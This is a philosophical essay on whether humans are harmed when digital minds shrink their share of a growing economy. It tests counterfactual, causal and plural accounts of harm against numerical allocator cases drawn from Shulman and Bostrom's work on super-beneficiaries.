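# Baselines for Harm When the Human Share of Resources Shrinks

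## The case of a smaller share of a larger economy

A baseline is the situation we compare a person's actual situation with to decide whether something has harmed them. A woman who inherits £20,000 from her aunt is richer than she was last week, but poorer than she would have been if her aunt had kept to an earlier will that left her £50,000. Whether the change of will harmed her, or only left her without a larger gift, depends on which comparison counts. Usually the comparisons give the same answer, so nobody has to choose between them. A broken leg, for example, leaves a person worse off than before the accident, worse off than they would have been without it, and badly off by any sensible fixed standard. Philosophers have built their main accounts of harm on these three kinds of comparison.

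The comparisons are more likely to give conflicting results in an economy that humans share with digital minds, which run on computer hardware and are assumed here to have interests that count morally. Such an economy might grow so much that humans own more than they ever have, but only a small fraction of the whole and less than someone had led them to expect. It is not obvious whether anyone would have harmed them in that case.

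### Digital minds and super-beneficiaries

Digital minds "remain, for now, largely hypothetical" (Shiller 2026, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*). In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already took the subject seriously.

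Some digital minds might also make far better use of resources than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, define a super-beneficiary as a being "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". The term replaces Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature in a 1974 thought experiment that gains more from each sacrifice other people make for it than those people lose. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary. It might need far fewer resources than a human to have the same standard of living. Fast hardware might let it live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Its designers might leave out the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures, or give it wants that take almost no resources to satisfy, such as the wish that somebody press a particular red button at least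 once.

Shulman and Bostrom's list begins with reproduction, since anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum essay, reasonably objects that many digital minds may have large claims collectively even if none is better than a human at turning resources into well-being. The other routes are also in doubt. Caviola and Saad asked what share of all digital well-being would belong, ten years after the first digital mind, to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. Their question concerns capacity, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's test concerns efficiency. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was zero. Some respondents saw no commercial reason to build such minds, and some doubted that welfare scales with computing power.

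The puzzle about baselines arises even if these doubts are correct, because it requires only a population of digital minds with some claim on resources. If an allocator (the person, institution or AI system that decides who gets which resources) cares only about total well-being, super-beneficiaries also give it a reason to leave humans with nothing.

### Three policies and three minimum levels

Shulman and Bostrom accept that simple utilitarianism has this result, and they look for a compromise. They compare policy A, which gives humans 100% of resources, policy B, which gives super-beneficiaries 100%, and policy C, which gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, should find C about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human point of view, they suggest, C "may also be 90+% as desirable" as A, because digital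 minds would make the world richer by many orders of magnitude. So it seems attractive, before anyone knows how things will turn out, to make C more likely and A and B less likely. Their reasons include realpolitik and the risk of moral error.

The argument depends heavily on the 90% figure, which Shulman and Bostrom do not derive. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* supplies the likely missing premise, which is that extra resources do less and less for people who already have plenty. The essay also notes that Bostrom's earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, suggested that a rich future might contain new ways for humans to live well that require far more resources. In that case, the benefit of extra resources would not diminish so soon.

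We can calculate how quickly they would have to fall off. Suppose that well-being rises with the logarithm of resources and is zero at subsistence. If the whole economy is N times what humans need to subsist, policy C is (log₁₀ N − 4) / log₁₀ N times as good for humans as policy A, which reaches 90% only when N is 10⁴⁰. Now suppose instead that well-being approaches a ceiling, following the curve x / (x + k), where x is what humans hold and k is the amount that would bring them halfway to the ceiling. Then an economy of 90,000 times k is enough to reach 90%. The 90% claim therefore depends as much on a ceiling on human well-being as on economic growth.

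Even if the number is right, it doesn't settle whether policy C harms humans. It compares policy C with policy A, which gives humans the most they could possibly have. Getting a tenth less than that might be a harm or a missed benefit, and these humans would still be far richer than anyone alive today.

In a later list of theses, which they put forward "very tentatively", Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, propose that all of humanity should have a significant slice of the gains. They name three possible minimum levels and call the cases for them "plausible but decreasingly strong":

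- Everybody gets access to at least a fantastically good life, with the option of "posthuman" paths of development.
- Everybody has at least one quadrillionth of the total resources in the accessible universe, assuming that no extraterrestrials have a claim to them.
- Incumbent humanity controls a significant fraction, for example 10%, of all accessible natural resources and wealth, with a broad distribution.

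These minimums differ in kind as well as in generosity. The first is a standard for how well a life goes, and it could stay fixed however rich everyone else became. The other two rise with total resources. With about eight billion people alive, a quadrillionth each comes to 0.0008% of the whole, which is roughly a twelfth of what humans get under policy C, while 10% is a thousand times what they get under that policy. Someone with a fantastically good life and a quadrillionth of the universe would meet the first two minimums but could still complain, under the third, that their share was too small by a factor of 12,500.

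### The numbers

A simple example allows different baselines to be compared on the same facts. Humans start with 100 units of resources, the whole economy. Digital minds then arrive and raise the total to 10,000 units, and the allocator gives humans 200.

The absolute holding of humans, the amount of resources they have, has doubled from 100 to 200, while their share of all resources has dropped from 100% to 2%. For simplicity, the number of humans stays the same and they divide their holding evenly, so each person's holding and share change in the same proportion as the group's.

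In this case, ordinary growth without digital minds would have brought humans to 150 units. If the allocator had not chosen this division, it would have followed a fallback plan that gave humans 50. It had publicly announced that humans would get a tenth of the economy, or 1,000 units, which matches the 10% in Bostrom and Shulman's third minimum. There are 999 digital minds for each human, so an equal split per head would give humans a thousandth of the total, or 10 units. Humans need 40 units to subsist.

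| Baseline | Human holding at that baseline | Actual holding of 200, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split per head | 10 | gain of 190 |
| Subsistence | 40 | gain of 160 |
| The allocator's fallback plan | 50 | gain of 150 |
| Before digital minds | 100 | gain of 100 |
| No digital minds | 150 | gain of 50 |
| The announced tenth | 1,000 | loss of 800 |

The verdicts in the right-hand column range from a gain of 190 to a loss of 800, even though humans hold 200 units in every row. None of this variation reflects a disagreement about what happened.

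The economy in this case grows a hundredfold, which is small compared with the growth Shulman and Bostrom have in mind. Policy C would be deadly at this scale, because 0.01% of 10,000 is a single unit. The total would have to reach 400,000 for a 0.01% share to keep humans alive, and two million for it to give them the 200 units they have in the case.

The equal split depends entirely on the headcount. With 49 digital minds to each human, it would give humans the 200 they already have. With one to each human, it would give them 5,000, and the gain in the top row would become a loss of 4,800. Shiller, who counts systems by observable traits such as stable goals and personality without deciding whether they feel anything, thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Billions would be roughly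 one for each human. A ratio of 999 to one means about eight trillion, which fits a later or stranger world, though copying could produce that many minds quickly.

The low figure does illustrate a danger that Shulman and Bostrom describe. If fast-reproducing digital minds have as good a claim to a basic income as humans do, an equal payment to everyone would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. But an allocator can treat people as equals without paying them equally. The same forum essay points out that many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and that few people consider this unfair. An allocator that took need into account could give each human more than it gave each digital mind without favouring humans as such.

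The table is in units of resources, but most accounts of harm are about well-being, which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. On the logarithmic curve, with zero at the subsistence level of 40 units, the rise from 100 to 200 adds 0.69 to human well-being, and the drop from 1,000 to 200 takes away 1.61. The loss is eight times the gain in resources but only a little over twice the gain in well-being. Counting resources also understates the difference between living and dying. Humans with 50 units live and humans with 10 die, though the gap is only 40 units. As long as more resources always make a human life go better, switching to well-being changes the sizes in the table but not the signs. If the worth of a holding depends on what others hold, even a sign could flip.

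### Harming and failing to benefit

Five of the six rows show a gain, so the dispute is mostly about the last one, in which humans have 200 units instead of the 1,000 the allocator had announced. On one description, the allocator harmed them by 800. On another, it gave them 100 more than they had before and failed to benefit them by a further 800, meaning that it left them without a good it could have given them but did not harm them.

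Philosophers often illustrate the difference between harming someone and failing to benefit them with a story discussed in *Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg 2023). Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, yet it seems absurd to say that Batman harmed him. *Harm* (Hanna 2016) quotes Ben Bradley's diagnosis: "Merely failing to benefit someone does not constitute harming that person." If a thief had taken the same clubs from Robin's garage, people would readily call it harm, although Robin ends up without them in both stories.

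A second story in Carlson and colleagues is closer to the numerical case. Batman has bought two sets of clubs, one very good and one even better. He gives Robin the very good set, but would otherwise have given him the better one. Robin is much better off than before and somewhat worse off than he would have been. Carlson and colleagues find it counterintuitive to say that this gift harms Robin. The 200 units look like the very good set, except that the allocator had told humans to expect the better one.

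Whether a smaller share counts as a harm or as a failure to benefit can matter a lot, because many people hold that the reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to benefit them. Philosophers have written a great deal about a related asymmetry, between doing harm and allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists believe that doing harm is no worse than merely allowing it, and their opponents almost universally disagree. Warren Quinn, one of those opponents, held that people have a stronger right against someone's doing them harm than against someone's allowing it, so doing harm takes far weightier considerations to justify. This contrast differs from the one between harming and failing to benefit, since a bystander who lets a child drown allows a harm, whereas Batman, if Bradley is right, neither does nor allows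 one. But on both contrasts, an allocator that has harmed humans owes them a stronger justification than one that has been less generous than it might have been. A strict consequentialist allocator would have no use for the label "harm" and would only compare outcomes.

Whether something counts as harm can even settle whether anyone may create super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom consider the view that people have duties only to those who already exist. On that view, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and people have a duty not to create them if doing so would harm existing people. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject so strict a view, since it also implies that no one has a moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, but they allow that weaker versions may appeal to more people. Anyone who holds some version of the view needs to know what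 counts as harm. In the numerical case, humans have 200 units with digital minds and would have had 150 without them, so by that comparison creating digital minds left humans 50 units better off. If the allocator had followed its fallback plan, creating them would have left humans 100 units worse off.

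## Worse off than one would otherwise have been

On the counterfactual account, an event harms a person if and only if they would have been better off had it not occurred, and benefits them if and only if they would have been worse off. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, rejects this account but thinks it is probably the most widely held account of harm.

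Philosophers usually explain "would have been" in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. The closest world without an event is the one where the event doesn't happen and as little else as possible differs from the actual world. Let W be a person's well-being in the actual world and W* their well-being in the closest world without the event. The event harms them if W* is greater than W, and the size of the harm is W* − W. If W is greater, the event benefits them by W − W*.

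An allocator also needs to judge acts it has not yet performed. For such an act, Carlson takes the closest world in which it happens and compares that world with the world most like it in which the act does not happen. Suppose you are at home, and better off than anyone who has escaped from a labour camp. On this account, escaping from a labour camp would still benefit you, because in the closest world where you escape, you are better off than if you had stayed in the camp.

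The account is simple, and it explains how death can harm someone who never experiences being dead, because their life as a whole would have contained more well-being if they had lived on. It also covers harm that leaves a person's condition unchanged. *Harm and Causation* (Northcott, 2015) gives the example of somebody who prevents a surgeon from curing your blindness. You remain blind, but you have missed the sight you would have had. Northcott argues that to harm someone is to cause them to be worse off, and that finding out what caused a person's state requires asking how things would have gone otherwise.

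On this account, only the gap between W and W* matters. The philosopher Matthew Hanser objected that pushing a poor person into hardship is worse than imposing an equal decline on someone who stays comfortable. Northcott replies that the declines are not equal if we measure well-being properly, because losing the same amount of money lowers a poor person's well-being more. In the numerical case, humans have 150 units more than under the fallback plan and 800 fewer than the announced tenth. On the logarithmic curve, the 150 units are worth 1.39, nearly as much as the 800-unit shortfall.

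### Which event to assess

On the counterfactual account, whether humans are harmed in the numerical case depends on which event we assess. If the event is the creation of digital minds, humans have 50 units more than the 150 they would have had through ordinary growth. If it is the allocator's decision to adopt this division, they have 150 more than under the fallback plan. If it is the allocator's departure from the announced tenth, they have 800 fewer than if the allocator had kept to it.

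The last two verdicts are consistent. The allocator departed from the announced tenth by adopting this division, but "departing from the tenth" covers more conduct than "adopting this division". An allocator departs from the tenth if it gives humans any amount other than 1,000, such as 200 or 50. If we imagine that it did not depart, we therefore rule out every amount except 1,000. If we imagine that it did not adopt this division, we rule out only the 200, and the fallback plan takes its place.

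Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* describes a medical case with the same structure. Arya has a painful disease and can take one of three drugs. A red drug would cure her. One blue drug would relieve some symptoms but leave her with a life not worth living, and a second blue drug would do nothing, leaving her even worse off. She takes the first blue drug, and would otherwise have taken the second. On the counterfactual account, taking the first blue drug benefits her, but taking a blue drug at all harms her.

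Humans who say the allocator harmed them and an allocator that claims to have benefited them can therefore both be right, and the account has no rule for choosing between their descriptions. Northcott thinks a counterfactual is tractable only if it concerns the absence of a particular event. An allocator's decision is a particular event, and the allocator's records might show what it would have done instead, but the creation of digital minds would consist of countless decisions over many years. The example stipulates 150 units, but a real estimate of how the economy would have grown without digital minds would be far less certain.

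### Withheld gifts

The counterfactual account counts some acts as harms even though they seem only to withhold a benefit. Feit (2019), in *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, calls this the problem of omission. In one example, the Joker persuades Batman to keep a set of golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman's decision harmed Robin.

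The account doesn't count every failure to benefit someone as harm. In a case that Carlson and colleagues take from Justin Klocksiem, a defender of the account, Clark considers giving Jimmy the $50 bill in his pocket and decides not to. Had Clark not made that decision, he might have stayed undecided or forgotten about it. Jimmy would then have been no better off, so on this account the decision did not harm him. Robin's case is different because Batman would have given him the clubs.

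An announced share is not necessarily the share humans would otherwise have received. The allocator announced a tenth, or 1,000 units, but if it had not given humans 200, it would have given them 50. Its decision therefore differs from Batman's, and the account implies harm only if we assess the allocator's departure from its announcement.

Even Clark's innocence depends on there being no negative events, such as Jimmy's not receiving $50. If that is an event, Jimmy would have been better off had it not occurred, so it harms him. Even if he did get the $50, not receiving $1,000 would harm him. By the same reasoning, not receiving the whole economy would harm humans with 200 units by 9,800 units.

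In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Klocksiem (2012) answered the problem of omission and four other objections by appealing to context and two further distinctions. He argued that what would have happened without an event depends partly on the context in which we ask. Carlson tests this reply on one of Klocksiem's examples, a case of preemption, in which one event causes a loss that another would otherwise have caused. Someone breaks a man's legs, and a second attacker, who would have killed him, finds him injured and leaves him alone. Klocksiem says that if the first attacker was malicious and knew nothing of the second, we may compare the broken legs with a world in which nobody attacks, so the injury harms the man. He says that if the first attacker was trying to save the man's life, we should compare the broken legs with his death, so the injury benefits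 him.

Carlson doubts that an attacker's intentions should matter so much to whether the victim is harmed, and he complains that Klocksiem never clearly explains what a context is. Both objections also apply to allocators. One allocator might give humans 200 units to protect them from the fallback plan, while another might give them 200 to save more for digital minds. Humans would lead the same lives under either, so it is hard to see why only the second allocator would have harmed them.

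Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, accepts that Robin suffers a harm but denies that Batman does him harm. To do him harm, Batman would have to be causally or morally responsible for a final harm, which is an event that is harmful in itself and not because of what it leads to. The pain of a stubbed toe is a final harm, while the stubbing is only an instrumental one. An agent is causally responsible for a final harm if they start, or contribute substantially to, the chain of events that produces it. They are morally responsible if they breach an obligation in causing it or in failing to prevent it. Batman meets neither condition, because he only keeps his clubs and owes Robin nothing.

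Carlson and colleagues reply that just as someone who performs a kick kicks, someone who does something that harms Robin harms him. Klocksiem also needs there to be a final harm that Batman's decision leads to. The only plausible candidates they can find are negative events, such as Robin's not being happier, and those would bring back the harm of 9,800 units.

Their objection from the two sets of clubs is the most damaging in the case of allocators. Batman gives Robin the very good set when he would otherwise have given him the better one. Because he does this actively, he harms Robin on Klocksiem's principles, though he would have done no harm by keeping both sets. Suppose an allocator would otherwise have kept its word and given humans 1,000 units, but instead actively raises their holding from 100 to 200. On the same principles, it harms them. Leaving them with 100 would have been passive,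 like keeping both sets of clubs, and would have done no harm unless the allocator owed them more. An allocator that wanted to avoid doing harm would therefore have a reason to give humans less.

### Harm and reasons for choosing

People normally have a reason to choose what would benefit them over what would harm them. Carlson argues that the counterfactual account breaks this connection. In his example, you can throw a dart at either of two boards. You win $1,000 for hitting the first board and $1,200 for hitting a thin ring around it, which you are not skilled enough to hit on purpose. The second board pays $100. If you hit the first board, you would otherwise have hit the ring. If you hit the second, you would otherwise have missed everything. The account therefore implies that hitting the first board would harm you and hitting the second would benefit you, yet you have no reason to aim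 at the second.

The same conflict arises with allocators. Suppose humans can choose between two allocators. The first would give them 200 units and would otherwise have given them 300. The second would give them 60 and would otherwise have given them 50. On the counterfactual account, the first would harm humans by 100 units and the second would benefit them by 10, but humans should obviously choose the first.

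Carlson considers instead comparing each act with the best one open to the agent. This gives the right answer in the darts case, but it also means that a man who gives a stranger $1,000 harms her if he could have given her $2,000. Likewise, any division harms humans if the allocator could have given them more, so giving them fewer than all 10,000 units might count as a harm.

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg turn this point into a condition that any account should meet: an act that would harm someone cannot leave them much better off than an alternative that would benefit them. In their example, you can press one of four buttons. The first would be very good for you, the second slightly less good, the third very bad and the fourth even worse. If you had not pressed the second, you would have pressed the first, and if you had not pressed the third, you would have pressed the fourth. By this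 baseline, the second button would harm you and the third would benefit you.

Feit defends the account against this argument. He objects to some of the counterfactuals in the examples because they allow a person's earlier preferences to differ to explain a later choice. Carlson and colleagues reply that if we held every earlier intention and decision fixed, most acts a person might have performed instead would be sheer mistakes. Feit also suggests that the condition seems true only because people overlook harms and benefits that several events produce together. Pressing the second button might harm you and yet belong to a group of events that jointly benefits you. Carlson and colleagues answer that such a group need not exist, and that even where it does, learning that pressing the button is part of it hardly makes it easier to believe that pressing it harms you.

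They have also argued more broadly that how well off a person would be with and without an event does not always settle whether the event would harm them. The numerical case gives this some support. Suppose humans get 200 units and would otherwise have got 50. It seems to matter whether the allocator could easily have given them 1,000 or was already giving them all it could, but on the counterfactual account, the verdict on its decision is the same either way.

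*Prudential Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg 2024) adds two more arguments that the account conflicts with prudence. Thieme modelled Arya's case on one from that paper. The blue drug benefits Arya on the counterfactual account, but she plainly lacks sufficient reason to take it when a cure is available.

### Who sets the contrast

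Several philosophers have tried to repair the account by changing what an act is compared with. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston 2025) examines the version that Alastair Norcross proposed in a 2020 book. For Norcross, an act harms a person if it leaves them worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have. Which alternative is appropriate depends partly on the conversation about the act, and an alternative is more likely to be the appropriate one if the speakers are consciously thinking about it.

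Norcross imagines that his father leaves him half an estate. Without a will he would have inherited all of it, but he has been a poor son and deserves nothing. People discussing his plans to invest the whole estate can truly say that the will harmed him, while people discussing his neglect of his father can truly say that it benefited him. In the same way, humans who had planned around 1,000 units could truly say among themselves that the allocator harmed them, while officials reviewing the fallback plan could truly say that the allocator benefited those humans. If the two groups met, they could argue about which alternative to discuss, and whoever controlled the agenda would have an advantage.

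Eggleston finds Norcross's view of harm very odd. It would allow someone to say, "Yesterday I truly called the act a harm, but it was not a harm." A person who knew everything about the act and its effects might still not know whether yesterday's claim was true. Competent speakers know that what "I" and "here" refer to depends on who is speaking and where, and Eggleston doubts that they could have missed the same thing about "harm". These are good objections to Norcross's theory of what the word means. But even if "harm" has one fixed meaning, humans and the allocator still need to know which comparison it involves.

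Eggleston compares the act with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing or had been absent. He agrees with Norcross that the closest-world reading fails, because an agent with worse alternatives in mind would too easily count as a benefactor. On Eggleston's reading, someone who slightly reduces a victim's pain when she could have stopped it entirely has behaved monstrously but has still benefited the victim. For the numerical case, we need to know what happens when the allocator does nothing. If humans keep their 100 units, giving them 200 is a benefit of 100. If the announced tenth takes effect automatically, giving them 200 is a harm of 800. Whether the allocation counts as a benefit or a harm then depends on whoever designed the system that runs in the allocator's absence.

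In Northcott's view, an event harms someone only relative to a particular alternative. Giving humans 200 units rather than 50 benefits them by 150, and giving them 200 rather than 1,000 harms them by 800. Once the alternative is specified, a claim about harm or benefit is as objective as any other claim about what would have happened.

He also says that norms guide which contrasts people choose. Suppose that a friend promises to water your plants while you are away, and forgets. The plants would have lived if either the friend or the Queen of England had watered them, but we blame only the friend, because norms make the friend's watering the natural contrast. An allocator that has publicly announced a tenth is more like the friend than the Queen, which favours the humans' choice of 1,000 as the contrast. However, the allocator might appeal to another norm, such as equal division per head,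 which would give humans 10 units. If the two sides then settle on a contrast by deciding what the allocator ought to have done, they cannot use the resulting harm as independent evidence that it acted wrongly.

Carlson raises a further problem, which he takes from Ben Bradley. Almost every act is worse for a person than some alternative and better than another. If all harm is relative to a contrast, almost every act both harms and benefits. Nobody could obey a rule against harming, and hardly anyone could break a rule requiring them to benefit people. If an allocator could divide the economy in any way, every division that gave humans some but not all of it would both harm and benefit them.

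Thieme tries to restore a single verdict that does not depend on which alternative the speakers have in mind. He asks whether the person's life is close enough to the best outcome the agent could bring about "to be worth wanting". It is close enough if it resembles the best available life more than the worst. An act benefits the person if it guarantees a life that is close enough, and harms them if it guarantees one that is not. In Arya's case, only the cure leads to a life that is close enough, so taking either blue drug harms her.

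Suppose that the allocator could have given humans 50, 200 or 1,000 units. On the logarithmic curve, the midpoint between the best and worst options is √(50 × 1,000), or about 224 units. Humans with 200 fall just below it, so the allocation harms them. But Thieme also counts trends in well-being when judging how similar two lives are, though they matter less than lifetime well-being. Humans rise from 100 units if they get 200 or 1,000, but decline if they get 50. Because 200 is so close to the midpoint, the upward trend might be enough to make the allocation a benefit. Thieme accepts that the line between harm and benefit is vague.

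The line between harm and benefit also moves with the allocator's options. If the allocator could have given humans as little as 30 units, the midpoint would drop to about 173, and the same 200 units would benefit them on levels alone. If the worst option were still 50 but the allocator could have given them the whole economy, the midpoint would rise to about 707, and 200 units would clearly harm them. Eggleston objects that Norcross's view might let extra buttons on a torturer's desk turn a harm into a benefit, and Thieme's account has a similar weakness. Thieme's account does at least let humans and the allocator argue about facts, since it depends on what the allocator could have done, but the allocator would probably know much more about that.

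## Losses that would have happened anyway

The counterfactual account has trouble with losses that a second cause would have produced anyway. Nathan Hanna's *Harm* discusses an example from Ben Bradley in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would otherwise have killed him, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. On the counterfactual account, the heart attack therefore did not harm him. Bradley finds this hard to believe, because the cannonball seems irrelevant to whether the heart attack was harmful.

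This is preemption, as in Klocksiem's case of the two attackers, where the heart attack kills the victim before the cannonball can. In overdetermination, two causes act together and either alone would have been enough. Derek Parfit imagined two people who independently shoot a third at the same moment, each with a fatal shot. The victim would still have died if only one of them had fired, so on the counterfactual account neither shot harmed him.

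Suppose that humans already hold the announced tenth of the economy, 1,000 units, and allocator A cuts them to 200. If it had not, a rival, allocator B, would have made the same cut the next day. A can say that it deprived humans of only one day at the higher level. For someone with forty years left to live, that is about one part in 14,600 of the loss. B can say that it took nothing from them, because A had already made the cut. Humans have lost 800 units, but on the counterfactual account hardly any of that loss counts as harm done by either allocator. If A and B had issued their orders at the same moment, the loss would have been overdetermined, and on that account neither order would have harmed humans at all.

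A market can produce the same result without any allocator. Suppose that humans keep their 1,000 units if fewer than 4,000 firms bid against them, and only 200 otherwise. Now suppose 5,000 firms bid. No single firm's bid changed the human total, because humans would have kept the other 800 units only if at least 1,001 firms had stayed out.

In a different market, each of the 5,000 firms might take 0.16 units that nobody else would have taken. Humans would then be 0.16 units better off if any one firm were absent, so on the counterfactual account there would be 5,000 small harms, adding up to 800 units. An outsider would find it hard to tell the two markets apart, because that requires knowing which purchases other firms would have made instead.

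### Harm that several events do together

Parfit suggested that the two shooters harm their victim together, because he would have lived if both had acted differently. Neil Feit built this idea into a theory of plural harm. His *Bad things* (2023) keeps the counterfactual account for single events and extends it to groups of events.

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, state the basic version of such a theory. A group of events harms a person if and only if:

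- the person would have been better off if none of the events in the group had occurred, and
- no smaller group within it meets that condition.

The second clause excludes bystanders. Parfit pointed out that if Fred Astaire was dancing nearby, the victim would also have lived had both shooters and Astaire acted differently. Astaire doesn't count, because the victim would have lived if only the smaller group, the two shooters, had acted differently. The group is just the two shots, which harm the victim together in the way that pearls can form a circle together although no single pearl does.

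If A and B issue their orders at once, the two orders together leave humans 800 units worse off. Preemption is harder to handle, because B may see that A has acted and never issue an order. Feit calls this the problem of unavailable events, and he looks for actual events that make it true that the second loss would have followed. With a rival allocator, B's adoption of its plan is an obvious candidate. Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg object that such events never guarantee what would have happened. A court might have blocked B's plan, for instance. But the objection seems weak here, because the theory requires only that humans would have kept their 1,000 units if A had made no cut and B had made no plan.

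The one-day delay causes a different problem. Humans would have been better off by a day without A's cut. That makes A's cut a harmful group of one, so the pair fails the second clause. Feit deals with this by measuring harm in degrees. A group harms a person to a certain degree if the person would have been better off by that much without it and no smaller group within it makes the same difference. On this measure, A's cut harms humans by one day's loss, and A's cut together with B's plan harms them by the whole loss.

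On the basic version, any 1,001 bids in the market together harm humans, but the full group of 5,000 does not, because it contains smaller groups that do. Feit wants to count the full group as harmful too, so he adds that a group is harmful if it consists entirely of harmful groups that do the same amount of harm. On this version, the 5,000 bids together harm humans by 800 units, and a firm bidding in an unrelated market is still excluded from the group, as Astaire is.

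Jedenheim Edling (2021), in *A new principle of plural harm*, argues that Feit's theory leaves some people out of harmful groups they should belong to. In a case from Alastair Norcross, one man tricks another into drinking poison. The bitter taste sends the victim to a soda machine, where an assassin shoots him before the poison takes effect. Without the poison he would never have met the assassin, so on Feit's theory the poisoning is a harmful group by itself and the shooting isn't part of any harmful group.

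The same thing could happen with allocators. Suppose A orders a cut that takes effect in a week. Humans move 800 units into B's care, mistakenly hoping that A cannot reach them there, and B takes the units before the cut takes effect. Without A's order, humans would have kept everything, so B belongs to no harmful group even though B has the units.

To include the assassin again, Jedenheim Edling changes the second clause. It now requires that the person would have been no better off if any single event in the group had occurred without the others. The shot would have killed the victim without the poison, so it now counts. He illustrates a drawback of the new clause with two torturers, one of whom would have caused less pain if he had acted alone. This milder torturer belongs to no harmful group. Jedenheim Edling does not find this seriously disturbing, since the other torturer still harms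 the victim. The problem is more troubling with rival allocators. If B had planned to leave humans with 201 units instead of 200, B's plan would no longer belong to any harmful group, and the only harm left would be the one unit (and one day) that humans lost through A's cut. Feit's version in degrees handles this case better, because it still counts the loss of 800 as a harm that the two did together.

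Carlson and colleagues think neither theory can be repaired. Their example is a man who takes two painkillers for a terrible headache. Either pill alone would have cured it, but the two together also give him mild heartburn. He would have been better off taking only one, so each pill harms him, and on both theories the two together harm him too. But without either pill he would still have had the headache, so both theories also imply that the two together benefit him, and nothing can be both harmful overall and beneficial overall for the same person.

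Feit could avoid this problem by going back to the basic version, which does not combine harmful groups into larger ones. But then he would have to deny that people harm someone together in what look like the clearest cases of joint harm. In an example from Carlson and colleagues, two people each inject a third with a substance that is harmless on its own, and the mixture kills him. On the basic version, each injection harms the victim, but the two together do not. The same happens in the market case if exactly 4,000 firms bid. Every firm is then decisive, so there are 4,000 separate harms of 800 units each, although humans lost only 800 units in all. Yet the 4,000 bids together do not harm anyone.

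Their objection about a late shooter matters most for allocators. One person shoots another dead, and afterwards a second person fires into the body. If the first had not fired, the second shot would have killed the victim. All the theories of plural harm count both shots equally as part of the harmful pair, though the second did nothing to the victim. Suppose B issues its order out of habit the day after A's, when nothing is left to cut. Feit's theory explains why humans have a complaint about the two orders together, but not why they would have a stronger complaint about A's.

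### Harmful in one respect

Hanna defends the counterfactual verdict on Batman's heart attack by distinguishing events that are harmful overall from events that are harmful in some respect, or *pro tanto*. Life-saving invasive surgery, for example, is harmful in one respect but beneficial overall. Batman's heart attack is harmful in one respect because it hurts, and in another because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive him of his future. But because the cannonball would have killed him a moment later, the heart attack does not harm him overall unless it hurts more than the cannonball would have.

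Hanna points out that even Bradley concedes that if Batman knew he would die either way, he probably would not care which of the two killed him, and would be right not to. Hanna reaches the same verdict when the back-up cause is another person's free act, but he has a separate rule for agents who would themselves have done something worse. By his reasoning, A's cut harmed humans in one respect, but the only overall harm was the lost day.

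This fits what humans would have had reason to do beforehand. If they had known about B's plan, they would have gained very little by stopping A alone and a great deal by stopping both. But Hanna relies on plural harm to explain why the heart attack is harmful beyond being painful, so his defence also faces the problem of the late shooter. It implies that B's useless order would be harmful in the same respect as A's.

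### Why Johansson and Risberg reject the repairs

Johansson and Risberg argue that attempts to save the counterfactual account keep failing when the agent could have left the victim alone. In a case from Klocksiem, an attacker breaks a man's legs, which saves him from a second attacker who would have killed him. Johansson and Risberg add that the first attacker could instead have calmed the second one down, and the man would have survived unhurt. The first attacker would never have done this, so the counterfactual account still implies that breaking the man's legs did not harm him, though Johansson and Risberg think it clearly did.

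Suppose, similarly, that A could have vetoed B's cut but would not have bothered. A's claim that humans would have lost the 800 units anyway is still true, but it sounds much worse. Thieme says such problems arise because the counterfactual account judges every act by the same criterion, when only some acts, the relevant alternatives, bear directly on the prudential question a situation raises. If the veto is a relevant alternative, that may be why it weakens A's excuse. Johansson and Risberg reject the simpler remedy of comparing each act with the best one open to the agent. That comparison would count far too many acts as harms, as Carlson's $1,000 gift showed.

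They suspect that the trouble is general. Whichever possible situation we choose for comparison, there will be cases in which a person's well-being in that situation is irrelevant to whether an event harmed them. With Carlson, they suggest that to harm someone is to affect their well-being negatively, and that no purely counterfactual analysis can capture what "affect" means. (A newer repair, the worse-than-nothing account, fails when an agent performs several actions at once, according to Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*.)

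As Johansson and Risberg acknowledge, the failure of several repairs doesn't prove that none could work. Their suggestion separates A from B, since A's order affected humans and B's did not. But it doesn't give the size of the harm, which an allocator needs to know if it must compensate people.

### Causing a worse state

On the causal account, to harm someone is to cause them to be worse off. This seems to fit the case of the rival allocators, because A's order moved the units and B's plan moved nothing. But on the simplest theory of causation, one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. Without A's order, humans would still have been down to 200 units by the next day. So on that theory A did not cause them to have only 200 units from that day on, and the original problem returns.

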